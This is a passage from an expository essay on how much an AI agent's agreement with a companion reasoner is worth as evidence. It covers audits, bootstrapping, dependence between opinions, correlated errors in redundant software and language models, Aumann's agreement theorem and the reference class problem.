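The audits therefore can't confirm the 98.8% accuracy that the formula gives for two independent, 90% reliable reasoners, but they can rule out much lower accuracy. In the example where agent and companion were each 80% reliable and shared 22 errors, about 13% of their agreed verdicts were wrong. The chance that 60 random audits of such a pair would find at most one error is less than 1 in 500.

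These figures can also be used to estimate the two reasoners' average reliability. One failure in 60 suggests about 2.7 shared errors among the 164 agreed verdicts. Each shared error counts as two wrong verdicts, and the disagreements add 36 more, so about 41.5 of the 400 verdicts would be wrong, for an average reliability of roughly 90%. The agent would have to audit some of the disagreements to find out which reasoner is better.

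A record of agreement is less reassuring if the agent audited only the questions that were easy to settle. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the work it is judging, so rates measured on one AI agent's work may not hold for another's. It recommends auditing a random sample in which each case has a known chance of selection. For example, our agent could audit a random half of the short questions and a random tenth of the long ones, then count each audited short question twice and each audited long one ten times.

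The agent should also count "yes" and "no" separately, since an agreed yes can be much less trustworthy than an agreed no when true yes answers are rare. Both reasoners said yes to the new question. If only five of the 60 audited verdicts were yes, the record contains very little evidence about yes verdicts. Even if all five were correct, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the new yes is correct, and the upper bound on the error rate is 45%.

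When audits are scarce, the agent can combine them with its unaudited verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a small set of human labels, a larger set of AI verdicts, and limits on how often the AI judge can be wrong. The limits slightly bias the estimate but make it less variable, and they help most when there are few labels.

### Grading the companion by one's own answers

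An agent that can't audit any answers may be tempted into what philosophers call bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think something is wrong with this kind of reasoning. The agent uses its own verdicts as the answer key, so it marks the companion right on the 164 questions where they agreed and concludes that the companion is fairly reliable. It then becomes more confident in its own verdicts because a reliable companion shares them.

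Their standard example, from Jonathan Vogel, is a driver called Roxanne, who has no idea whether her fuel gauge works. She reads "full", believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she credits the gauge with a perfect record. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, breaks her reasoning into steps. Adapted to the agent and companion, the argument goes like this:

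1. The agent is justified in believing each of its own verdicts.
2. If so, it is justified in believing that the companion was right each time the companion gave the same verdict.
3. If so, it is justified in believing that the companion was right on all 164 of those questions.
4. If so, it is justified in believing that the companion is reliable.
5. A reliable companion's agreement gives the agent more reason to believe its own verdicts.

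The agent ends up more confident than it began, without checking any answers. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject one of the steps that led to it.

Some philosophers reject the second because we can sometimes see that one claim follows from another without gaining support for the claim that follows. For example, someone who sees a red wall can't use its color to rule out that the wall is white and lit by red light, since it would look the same. Barnett replies that a person who believes the wall is red still can't sensibly be neutral about whether it is white. In the same way, Roxanne can't sensibly believe both that the tank is full and that the gauge reads full while staying neutral about whether the gauge is right.

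Others accept each judgment separately but reject the third step, because small risks of error add up over a long run. Barnett replies that they often add up too slowly to justify rejecting it. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of giving ten correct readings in a row, while one that picks at random among five positions has about a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so. These figures also make the fourth step hard to reject, since anyone who believed that all ten readings were correct would have to stop thinking that the gauge was random. James Van Cleve accepts the whole procedure because he thinks we may otherwise have no answer to skepticism.

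Barnett rejects the first step. Roxanne should never have believed the readings outright, because she had no reason to think the gauge was reliable. Her confidence in a reading should equal the gauge's *expected reliability*, the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by how probable each one is. If she thinks the gauge is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss on a yes/no question, this is

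$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50\% = 75\%$$

Over a long series of readings, a perfect gauge would be right every time and a random one about half the time. Roxanne could be more than 75% confident in every reading only if she already thought the gauge was more likely to be perfect than random. When she later seems to discover that the gauge is reliable, she has already assumed it by trusting the readings too much.

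This seems the best diagnosis for the agent too, though Barnett suggests that people may be entitled to trust their own faculties without first showing that they are reliable. Even if that is right in general, it doesn't help an agent that has a specific reason to doubt its answer, such as having run out of time before finishing a calculation.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga uses bootstrapping to argue about disagreement. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and at the start you think the two of you are equally good at it. Nobody tells you who won. If, whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right, you will eventually be almost certain that you have the better record. After 36 disagreements, treated as independent, you would be about 99% confident of having been right in more than half of them. Elga concludes that you should have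 been only 50% confident each time. But if you knew beforehand that your friend judges badly in hot weather, you could favor your own verdict on a hot day, because that reason does not depend on who you think won the race.

A companion's agreement still has some value. Christensen points out in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that a reliable friend's answer can check one's own in a way that one's own answer can't check itself. This also helps with an objection from Thomas Kelly, which Wang discusses in *The Total Evidence View as a Case for Conciliationism*. Kelly argues that if we give weight to people's opinions as such, a lone thinker could justify a belief just by noticing that they hold it. Christensen can accept that other people's opinions are evidence without accepting this consequence.

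### When unaudited agreement is evidence

The agent can learn from agreement without assuming that its own verdicts are correct, by considering how probable the agreement was under each explanation it takes seriously.

Suppose there are two possibilities, which the agent considers equally probable. Either both reasoners are 90% reliable, or both are 60% reliable, and their errors are independent in either case. The strong pair would agree 82% of the time and the weak pair 52%. If they agree on eight questions out of ten, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the strong pair by

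$$\left(\frac{0.82}{0.52}\right)^{8} \times \left(\frac{0.18}{0.48}\right)^{2} \approx 5.4$$

The probability that they are the strong pair rises from 50% to 84%, and the agent's confidence in its next verdict rises from 75% to about 85%, before it hears the companion's answer to that question. This increase is justified even without an audit, because the comparison could also have lowered the agent's confidence. If they had agreed on only five of the ten, it would have fallen to about 62%. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rises and falls cancel out, so the agent can't expect the comparison to make it more confident, whereas Roxanne's procedure can only raise her opinion of the gauge.

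The result depends on which possibilities the agent considers at the outset. If the agent knows that its own verdicts are no better than coin tosses, it will agree with any companion about half the time, so it can learn nothing from the record about the companion's reliability. The agent also cannot use agreement to tell two reasoners who are both right 90% of the time from two who are both wrong 90% of the time.

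If the weak reasoners are still each 60% reliable but rely on the same faulty shortcut, they might both be right on 51% of questions and both wrong on 31%. They would then agree 82% of the time, exactly as often as the strong pair. Any number of agreements, such as 164 out of 200 questions, would be equally probable for either pair, so the agent's confidence that the pair is the strong one should stay at 50%, however long the record grows.

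A single audit of an agreed verdict can break this tie. The strong pair's agreed verdicts are correct 98.8% of the time and the weak pair's only 62%, so an audit that finds a verdict correct favors the strong pair by about 1.6 to 1, and one that finds it wrong favors the weak pair by 31 to 1. If the 60 audits were a fair sample, the 59 correct verdicts and one wrong verdict together favor the strong pair by more than 20 billion to 1.

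## When two reasoners count as independent

An audit exposes a shared error only after the fact, so an agent that can run only a few audits has to judge in advance how likely the companion is to make the same mistakes. Whether the two have been in contact is a poor test of this, though many people would rely on it. Strangers can make the same mistake for the same reason, and people who have talked can still catch each other's errors.

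### Causal separation and independent errors

Two reasoners are *causally separate* if neither one's verdict influences the other's. Independence, as defined earlier, concerns probabilities given the correct answer, not influence. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains how causally separate reasoners can fail to be independent. Suppose that sunny weather makes jurors more lenient and that the jurors never speak to each other. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's verdict of "innocent" makes it more probable that the day was sunny, and therefore that the next juror will say the same. Similarly, a misprint in a table of factors could keep two strangers' answers from being independent if both use the table.

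Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore hold fixed more than the correct answer. They define the *problem* as the answer and everything that influences more than one of the reasoners, such as the weather, the misprint or whatever makes the question hard. They prove that causally separate reasoners are independent given the problem, except in some cases where the reasoners' opinions, or the private causes of those opinions, help bring about the answer. For example, predictions of a bank run can start one. Nothing causes a number to be prime, so the exception doesn't arise in arithmetic.

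Causal separation is less reassuring than this theorem can make it look. The agent seldom knows everything that matters about the problem, and Boole's formula requires independence given the correct answer alone. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about the fuel gauge) imagines students who never copy from each other but whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly. If one student gets a question right, it is more likely to be on a well-taught topic, so the next student is more likely to have got it right too. The students' errors are therefore dependent for someone who doesn't know which topic the question is on, though not for someone who does.

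The gap between the two conditions can be very large. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both in teams of language models that made rough numerical estimates. Relative to the average error on each question, two teammates' errors were practically uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But the models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction, so across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91 on one data set, and those from different models had a correlation of 0.59.

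### Copied answers and shared methods

Barnett's main example is a logic exam. You don't know how to do a problem, so you look at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. The two-to-one majority would seem a good reason to side with Beth and Chad if you didn't remember seeing Chad copy from Beth. Most philosophers conclude that an opinion that depends completely on another adds no further support. Elga called a version of this principle "completely uncontroversial".

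Jennifer Lackey challenged it in 2013. In her view, the story leaves out how Chad copied. He may have checked Beth's answer, or at least made sure that she was reliable, in which case his agreement is worth something even though he got the answer from her. Or he may have parroted her, in which case he would have written down anything she wrote. Lackey agrees that a parroted opinion adds nothing, but she attributes this to Chad's irrationality. He is no longer the equal of Anna and Beth as a thinker, so we can discount him without a special principle about dependence.

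Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by how the chicken struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female, and the millions all judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should be about 50% confident that it is male, because one of two equally good methods has failed and nothing indicates which. Without Dawn's judgment, the millions' agreement would justify 90% confidence, the same as the judgment of any one of them.

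The chicken-sexers may be causally separate, since each could have discovered the method alone. Their verdicts are also trivially independent given the problem. The chick's strut determines every verdict, so once you know the strut, one verdict tells you nothing more about another. Yet all their verdicts together are only as much evidence as one. The same would be true of a thousand strangers who each worked out Mersenne's rule and called 2^67 − 1 prime.

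On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if, setting aside what the second person actually concluded, it is rational to be certain that they would reach that opinion given that the first person did. An opinion predictable in this way adds nothing. This covers the parrot and the chicken-sexers, and it also allows for Lackey's critical copier. If Chad sometimes corrects the answers he steals, his agreement with Beth adds some support, because you couldn't have been certain that he would end up agreeing with her. It adds none if he always keeps the stolen answer after "checking" it.

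Chad is harder to classify if he copies Beth's answer after checking only that she is reliable. If you don't know what he concluded about her, his agreement is evidence that he judged her reliable. If you already know that he did, his copying adds no evidence. Barnett points out that even if Chad missed the exam and never wrote an answer, his good opinion of Beth would still be a reason to trust hers. Lackey seems right that critical copying can supply evidence, and Barnett seems right that this evidence comes from the copier's assessment of the source.

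Predictability is not quite the whole story. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth unless it comes up six, and writes the opposite answer if it does. You can't predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but once you know Beth's answer his tells you only about the die. Barnett treats this as a mixture of dependence and unreliability. Bayes' rule handles all these cases with one fraction, by which the agent should multiply the odds that its own verdict is correct:

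$$\frac{P(\text{the companion agrees} \mid \text{the agent is right})}{P(\text{the companion agrees} \mid \text{the agent is wrong})}$$

The table applies this to an agent who is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions.

| How the companion reaches its verdict | Agrees when the agent is right | Agrees when the agent is wrong | Accuracy of agreed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 100% | 100% | 90% |
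| Copies unless a die shows six | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Copies, but corrects half of the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 94.7% |
| Works independently and is 90% reliable | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Is 90% reliable and never errs on the same question | 89% | 0% | 100% |

Barnett notes that milder versions of the case in the last row are realistic. If two people are each strong where the other is weak, their agreement can justify more confidence than agreement between two independent reasoners.

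A companion can also be dependent on some questions and independent on others. In another of Barnett's examples, Beth writes her confidence next to each answer. Chad copies her answer whenever she writes 90%, her maximum, and otherwise works the problem out himself. His agreement is therefore worthless on the answers she is most confident in. The agent should ask how the companion reached this particular verdict, as well as how it usually reaches its verdicts.

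### Why separate reasoners fail on the same questions

The companion's and the agent's errors will tend to coincide if some questions are harder than others, even if the companion copies nothing and has had no contact with the agent. The standard proof comes from engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, designers of critical systems hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined what happens when all the teams find the same inputs difficult.

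Let θ be the error rate on a particular question, meaning the proportion of a large population of reasoners who would get it wrong. Pick two reasoners from the population at random, without letting either choice affect the other. On that question, both are wrong with probability θ². The probability that both are wrong on a randomly chosen question is the average of θ² over all questions, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

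$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (\text{mean of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The variance is zero only if every question is equally hard (apart from questions that have no chance of coming up). Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence would imply. Eckhardt and Lee stress that independence depends on how much the error rate varies across questions, not on how low it is.

For example, suppose two reasoners each have a 1% chance of error on half of all questions and a 19% chance on the other half. Each is 90% reliable overall, so the mean error rate is 0.10. The error rate on each half differs from the mean by 0.09, so the variance is 0.09², or 0.0081. Both reasoners are wrong on 0.01 + 0.0081, or 1.81%, of questions, instead of 1%. Both are right on 81.81%, so about 97.8% of their agreed verdicts are correct.

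The overall drop from 98.8% is modest, but the two halves differ greatly. On the easy half, 99.99% of agreed verdicts are correct, compared with 94.8% on the hard half. An agent that needs a companion's help is probably facing a question from the hard half, and if it can tell that it is, it should use the 94.8% figure. Agreement is weak evidence of which half the question came from, since 41% of the agreed verdicts concern hard questions.

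Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over pairs from one population. They note that two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to reasoners from populations that find different things difficult. In the extended model, the covariance of the two error rates replaces the variance. If the companion finds the agent's hard half of the questions easy and the easy half hard, both are wrong on only 0.19% of questions, and about 99.8% of agreed verdicts are correct. So a companion with a different method can provide stronger evidence than an independent one of the same reliability, if the different method changes which questions it gets wrong.

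### Faults that no number of companions can reveal

On the hard questions in this example, reasoners are still right 81% of the time, so further independent attempts keep adding support. This no longer holds if some questions mislead everyone.

Suppose that 1% of questions contain a trap that makes every reasoner give the same wrong answer. On all the others, errors are independent and equally likely, at a rate that keeps each reasoner 90% reliable overall. A pair of such reasoners is wrong together on 1.82% of questions, almost exactly as often as the pair in the previous example. With two reasoners, you could hardly tell the difference from the record. With more, the two cases separate:

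| Reasoners who all agree | Accuracy if difficulty varies | Accuracy if 1% of questions are traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 98.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 97.4% |

If a proportion c of questions are traps, everyone is wrong together at least that often and right together at most 1 − c of the time. The odds that a unanimous answer is correct therefore have a ceiling of (1 − c)/c, which here is 99 to 1. The figures in the last column even fall after the third reasoner. Ten independent reasoners would all be right on only 39% of ordinary questions, while a trap always produces unanimity, so perfect agreement in a large group is evidence of a trap.

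The accuracy of majority votes has a similar limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that each voter is right with probability p, above one half, on easy problems and with probability 1 − p on misleading ones, such as judging whether someone is pregnant from a test that gave a false negative. As the group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the proportion of easy problems rather than 100%. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a majority vote among programs fails at least 5 times in a million, however many programs vote.

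The agent's 60 audits can't rule out such a ceiling. They turned up one shared error, which might have been two unlucky slips or a mistake that any number of companions would have made. To tell which, the agent would have to look at how the error arose.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies. Knight and Leveson published a direct test in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program separately and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions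 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program that they had tested heavily.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two times expected if their failures had been independent.

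Some of the causes were misunderstandings. Several conditions required the program to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to measure the angle formed at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds the numbers. Comparing cosines made programs fail together on only eight cases, so a shared misconception doesn't necessarily produce many shared errors.

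About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be because some parts of a task are harder than others, or because testing removes the odd, individual mistakes and leaves the ones that people naturally make. If testing works this way, it makes each program more reliable but makes the programs' remaining faults more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

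The experiment has limits as evidence about agreement. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same case may have given different wrong answers. Most of the programmers also had less than a year of work experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence can greatly overstate the reliability of separate programs, not that such programs are useless.

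### When language models make the same mistake

Language models have since made it possible to compare hundreds of separately built reasoners. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option. In one collection, covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options, they did so 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the wrong options would have given 33%. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. The overlap can be even greater in a specialized subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

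These percentages measure how well errors match once both models have made one. The agent also needs to know how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge simple claims as true or false, and split the rate of joint error into two parts. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

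$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two reasoners with the same error rates, the last term corresponds to Eckhardt and Lee's variance. In the example with an easy and a hard half, the correlation is only 0.09. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.4 on false claims. If two reasoners were each 90% reliable on yes/no questions and had a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong 3.7% of the time and about 95.8% of their agreed verdicts would be correct. The error rate of their agreed verdicts would be more than three times as high as if they were independent.

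Kim and colleagues found that two models' errors match more often when the models come from the same company, have the same basic architecture or are similar in size. In the larger collection, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the matching rate and a shared architecture about 8. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size.

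Better models can share a larger fraction of their errors and still make fewer shared errors in total, because they make fewer errors overall. Two models that are each 80% reliable and err independently are both wrong on 4% of questions, whereas two that are each 98% reliable and always err together are both wrong on 2%. The 98% pair is more trustworthy, but no more so than either of its models alone.

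Choosing a second model from a different company therefore helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the proportion rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, because it also depends on each model's own error rate. For models that interpret images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, so 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

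Deliberately choosing diverse models has had a small effect so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models chosen for diversity with otherwise similar groups. When both kinds of group answered the same number of questions, majority votes gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 in the diverse groups and 15.4 in the others. When four of the five models had to agree, the figures were 5.0 and 5.1.

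The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows what this does to unanimous verdicts. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another. On 1,000 items, all nine agreed 319 times, and they matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. The study converts the average correlation between errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes for k judges:

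$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With φ at 0.391, this gives 2.2 effective votes, which the title rounds to two. Adding more similar judges could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Difficulty, as measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or about 14% with a finer measure. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ is the error rate among the reasoners themselves, and a sentence pair that people find easy can still mislead most language models. On items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the confusions came from seeing a contradiction where the annotators did not. So an agent that finds a question easy can't infer that its companion is likely to get it right.

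Asking the same model again gives even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question in each run. On difficult science questions, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on about three quarters of the entries. In 48% of those entries, that answer was wrong. Repetition had removed random errors but not the ones the model made consistently. In a smaller comparison, some confident errors also appeared in models from Anthropic.

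Contradictions can reveal the mistakes two reasoners share, as well as those of a single reasoner, without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the frequency of such cases as a lower limit on shared error, because this method misses every case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data.

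### Agreement after a discussion

An agent and a companion who disagree may talk until they agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners must assign the same probability to a claim if they start from the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule on whatever each learns, and have *common knowledge* of each other's current probabilities for the claim. Common knowledge means that both know the figures, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

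The process is quick in a simple case. Suppose the agent and the companion both begin at 50%, are each 90% reliable and err independently, and each privately concludes yes. The agent announces 90%. The companion combines this with its own verdict and announces 98.8%. The agent can tell from that figure that the companion also concluded yes, and moves to 98.8% too. If the companion had concluded no, it would have announced 50%, and the agent would have moved to 50%. They end in agreement either way, so the evidence is the figure they agree on, not the fact that they agree.

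Aumann's theorem does not specify how long the conversation takes. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that two people with the same starting probabilities can, with high probability, come within ε of each other by exchanging at most on the order of 1/ε² bits. That is some constant multiple of 100 bits for a gap of 0.1, and of 10,000 bits for a gap of 0.01. The bound does not depend on how much each of them knows.

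The theorem needs some adjustment for the agent in our example. Reasoners who knew every consequence of the axioms would have nothing to discuss about prime numbers, so what each side "learns" must include the results of its own calculations. Aaronson also gave a procedure by which reasoners with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones closely enough that nobody could tell the difference from their conversation. But its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, and for a gap of ε = 0.1 that exponent is on the order of a million.

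Two reasoners can agree completely without having pooled what they know. Suppose the agent has worked out whether a number M has an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, and the companion has done the same for N. They want to know whether MN has an even number of prime factors. Each is 50% confident that it does, and hearing the other say "50%" changes nothing, so they agree. If either shared its result instead of its confidence, the other would know the answer.

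After a successful exchange, each person's odds already include the other's verdict, so multiplying their odds would count both verdicts twice. In the simple case, that would turn odds of 81 to 1 into 6,561 to 1. By Barnett's test, the final opinions are completely dependent, because anyone who knew the setup could predict one from the other.

Real reasoners are imperfect, so whether one will persuade another is not always predictable. In Barnett's example, Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. How much his agreement adds depends on how likely she was to convince him with a good argument and how likely with a bad one. Suppose Beth is 90% reliable and would persuade Chad 95% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. Persuading him then raises her confidence only to about 93%. If Chad were as reliable as Beth and had independently judged her answer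 correct, her confidence would rise to 98.8%.

Discussion can still improve the answer, because the companion may find a mistake. It is best for the companion to commit to a verdict before hearing the agent's, and for the two to compare their reasoning afterwards. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends a version of this policy for scientists. He argues that agreement among experts is a more reliable guide to truth if they don't simply take each other's word, though they may examine each other's evidence and arguments. In his view, this doesn't require experts to throw away the evidence of a trustworthy colleague's opinion, because what they believe, all things considered, can differ from what they report as experts. A doctor who gives a second opinion may privately put great weight on the first doctor's diagnosis, but still report only what the symptoms and test results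 show, because that is what the patient asked for.

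## Which future questions count as similar

Before the agent can apply its record to a new question, it must decide which past questions are similar. Every question belongs to many classes, and the agent's record may differ between them. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer in 1949. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that it affects the other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probabilities as frequencies. Until then, many philosophers had regarded it as a problem only for frequentists.

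### Three records for one question

Suppose the agent and its companion agree that the number of 60-step paths on a square grid that never visit the same point twice is divisible by 3. This is a counting problem that requires a long computation. The agent has audited 60 answers on which the two agreed. Of these, 12 involved long computations, and 3 of those 12 were counting problems. The only wrong answer among the 60 was to one of those 3 counting problems.

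| Class | Audits | Correct | Estimate by Laplace's rule | Plausible range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed verdicts | 60 | 59 | 0.97 | 92% to 99.9% |
| Long computations | 12 | 11 | 0.86 | 66% to 99.6% |
| Long counting problems | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 14% to 98% |

The last column excludes any accuracy so low that a record this good or better would occur less than 5% of the time, and any accuracy so high that a record this bad or worse would occur less than 5% of the time.

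The same audits yield both 97% confidence, which might be enough for an agent to act on the answer, and 60% confidence, which is little better than a coin toss.

The 0.60 depends heavily on Laplace's rule, which gives 0.5 when there are no audits and moves only a little after three. It also leaves out the other 57 audits, all of which found the shared verdict correct. One mistake is weak evidence that the shared verdict is less reliable on long counting problems than on the rest. If the mistake was equally likely to fall anywhere among the 60 audits, it had a 5% chance of falling among those three. That would be mildly surprising if the agent had singled out long counting problems beforehand, but not if it singled them out because the mistake was there, since any mistake belongs to some small class.

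### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest "reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled". This works well in simple cases. If 40% of dogs live at least twelve years but 70% of dachshunds do, and all you know about Flint is that he is a dachshund, you should be 70% confident that he will live that long.

The agent's answer depends on how many audits a class needs to count as suitable. The answer is 0.60 if three are enough, 0.86 if ten are needed, and 0.97 if fifty are needed. The advice doesn't include a threshold, but it needs one, because the narrowest class contains only the new question and has no record.

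There may also be no narrowest class to use. Suppose 20 of the audits concerned counting problems of any length, and the shared verdict was correct in 19 of them, for an estimate of 0.91. If three audits are too few, the agent must choose between long computations and counting problems, and neither class contains the other. Reichenbach recommended making no judgment in such cases. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, object that we assign probabilities to guide action when the evidence is inconclusive. In their example, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily, and heart disease affects 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers. They think our confidence that Fred will get it should be some combination of the two figures.

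It need not lie between them, though. If high cholesterol and smoking each raise the risk above average, a person with both may well have a risk above 15%. The same can happen to the agent. Its estimates correspond to odds of 30 to 1 for all agreed verdicts, 6 to 1 for long computations and 10 to 1 for counting problems. If length and subject matter affect accuracy separately, it should multiply the last two and divide by the overall odds, just as it would when combining two opinions that share a starting point:

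$$\frac{6 \times 10}{30} = 2$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, lower than the probability based on either class alone. The calculation assumes that long questions are no more likely than short ones to be counting problems, both among correct verdicts and among wrong ones. The agent may not know whether that is true.

### When a narrower class overrides a wider one

A narrow class can be a poor guide even when there is some information about it. Bacchus and colleagues imagine someone who knows that 70% to 80% of birds chirp, but only that somewhere between 0% and 99% of magpies do. It would be silly to replace the first range with the second when judging whether a particular magpie chirps. Henry Kyburg's rule avoids this by keeping the broader class's range whenever it falls entirely inside the narrower class's range.

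The agent's case is similar, since three audits provide very little evidence. But Kyburg's rule gives different answers depending on how the agent reports the audit results. The range for all agreed verdicts, 92% to 99.9%, extends slightly beyond the range for long counting problems, 14% to 98%, so the rule selects the narrower class, long counting problems. If the agent reports only lower limits, "at least 92%" falls inside "at least 14%", and the rule selects the wider class. Choosing between two standard ways of describing the same audits should not change the answer so much.

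John Pollock proposed that a narrower class overrides a wider one only if the two lead to contradictory conclusions. His theory concerns probabilities that reflect laws of nature, but the condition can also be applied to ordinary records. The agent's two ranges overlap, so the overall figure still applies under this condition. If the agent uses Laplace's estimates instead of ranges, 0.60 contradicts 0.97, so the narrower class overrides the wider one.

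Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, argues that both conditions too often let you rely on the frequency in the wider class. Suppose that 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and you want to know whether a certain ball is red. Its urn holds exactly 100 balls. You inspect them under a light that shows only which ones are white, and count 49. At most 51 can be red, and there may be far fewer, since the ones that aren't white could also be blue or green. Kyburg and Pollock would still have you be 51% confident that the ball is red, because nothing you have learned contradicts that figure. Thorn calls this unreasonable, since your count ruled out every proportion of red balls above 51% and none below it.

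Thorn instead compares what you know about the narrower class with what you would know about an anonymous group of the same size from the wider class. If the two differ in any way that bears on the question, the wider class's record no longer applies. This explains why a class containing only the new question doesn't override everything else. You know that the accuracy for that question alone is either 0% or 100%, but you would know the same about any single question.

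A second part of the test is whether the statistic comes mainly from the rest of the wider class. If at least 90% of birds can fly and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, then at least 9 in 11 birds and sea tortoises combined can fly. This gives no reason to think that Herman, a sea tortoise, can probably fly, because the birds account for the whole statistic. The agent's overall record has a milder form of this problem, since 48 of its 60 audits concerned short questions.

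The agent fails both parts of Thorn's test because it knows of a mistake on a long counting problem and knows that every audit outside that class went well. It should therefore stop applying the overall figure directly. Under Thorn's rule, it should instead use the *expected frequency* for long counting problems, calculated in the same way as the expected reliability of Roxanne's fuel gauge. That figure is 0.60 only if the agent considered every accuracy equally plausible before the three audits. Thorn's rule determines which class to use, but the agent must work out the expected frequency itself.

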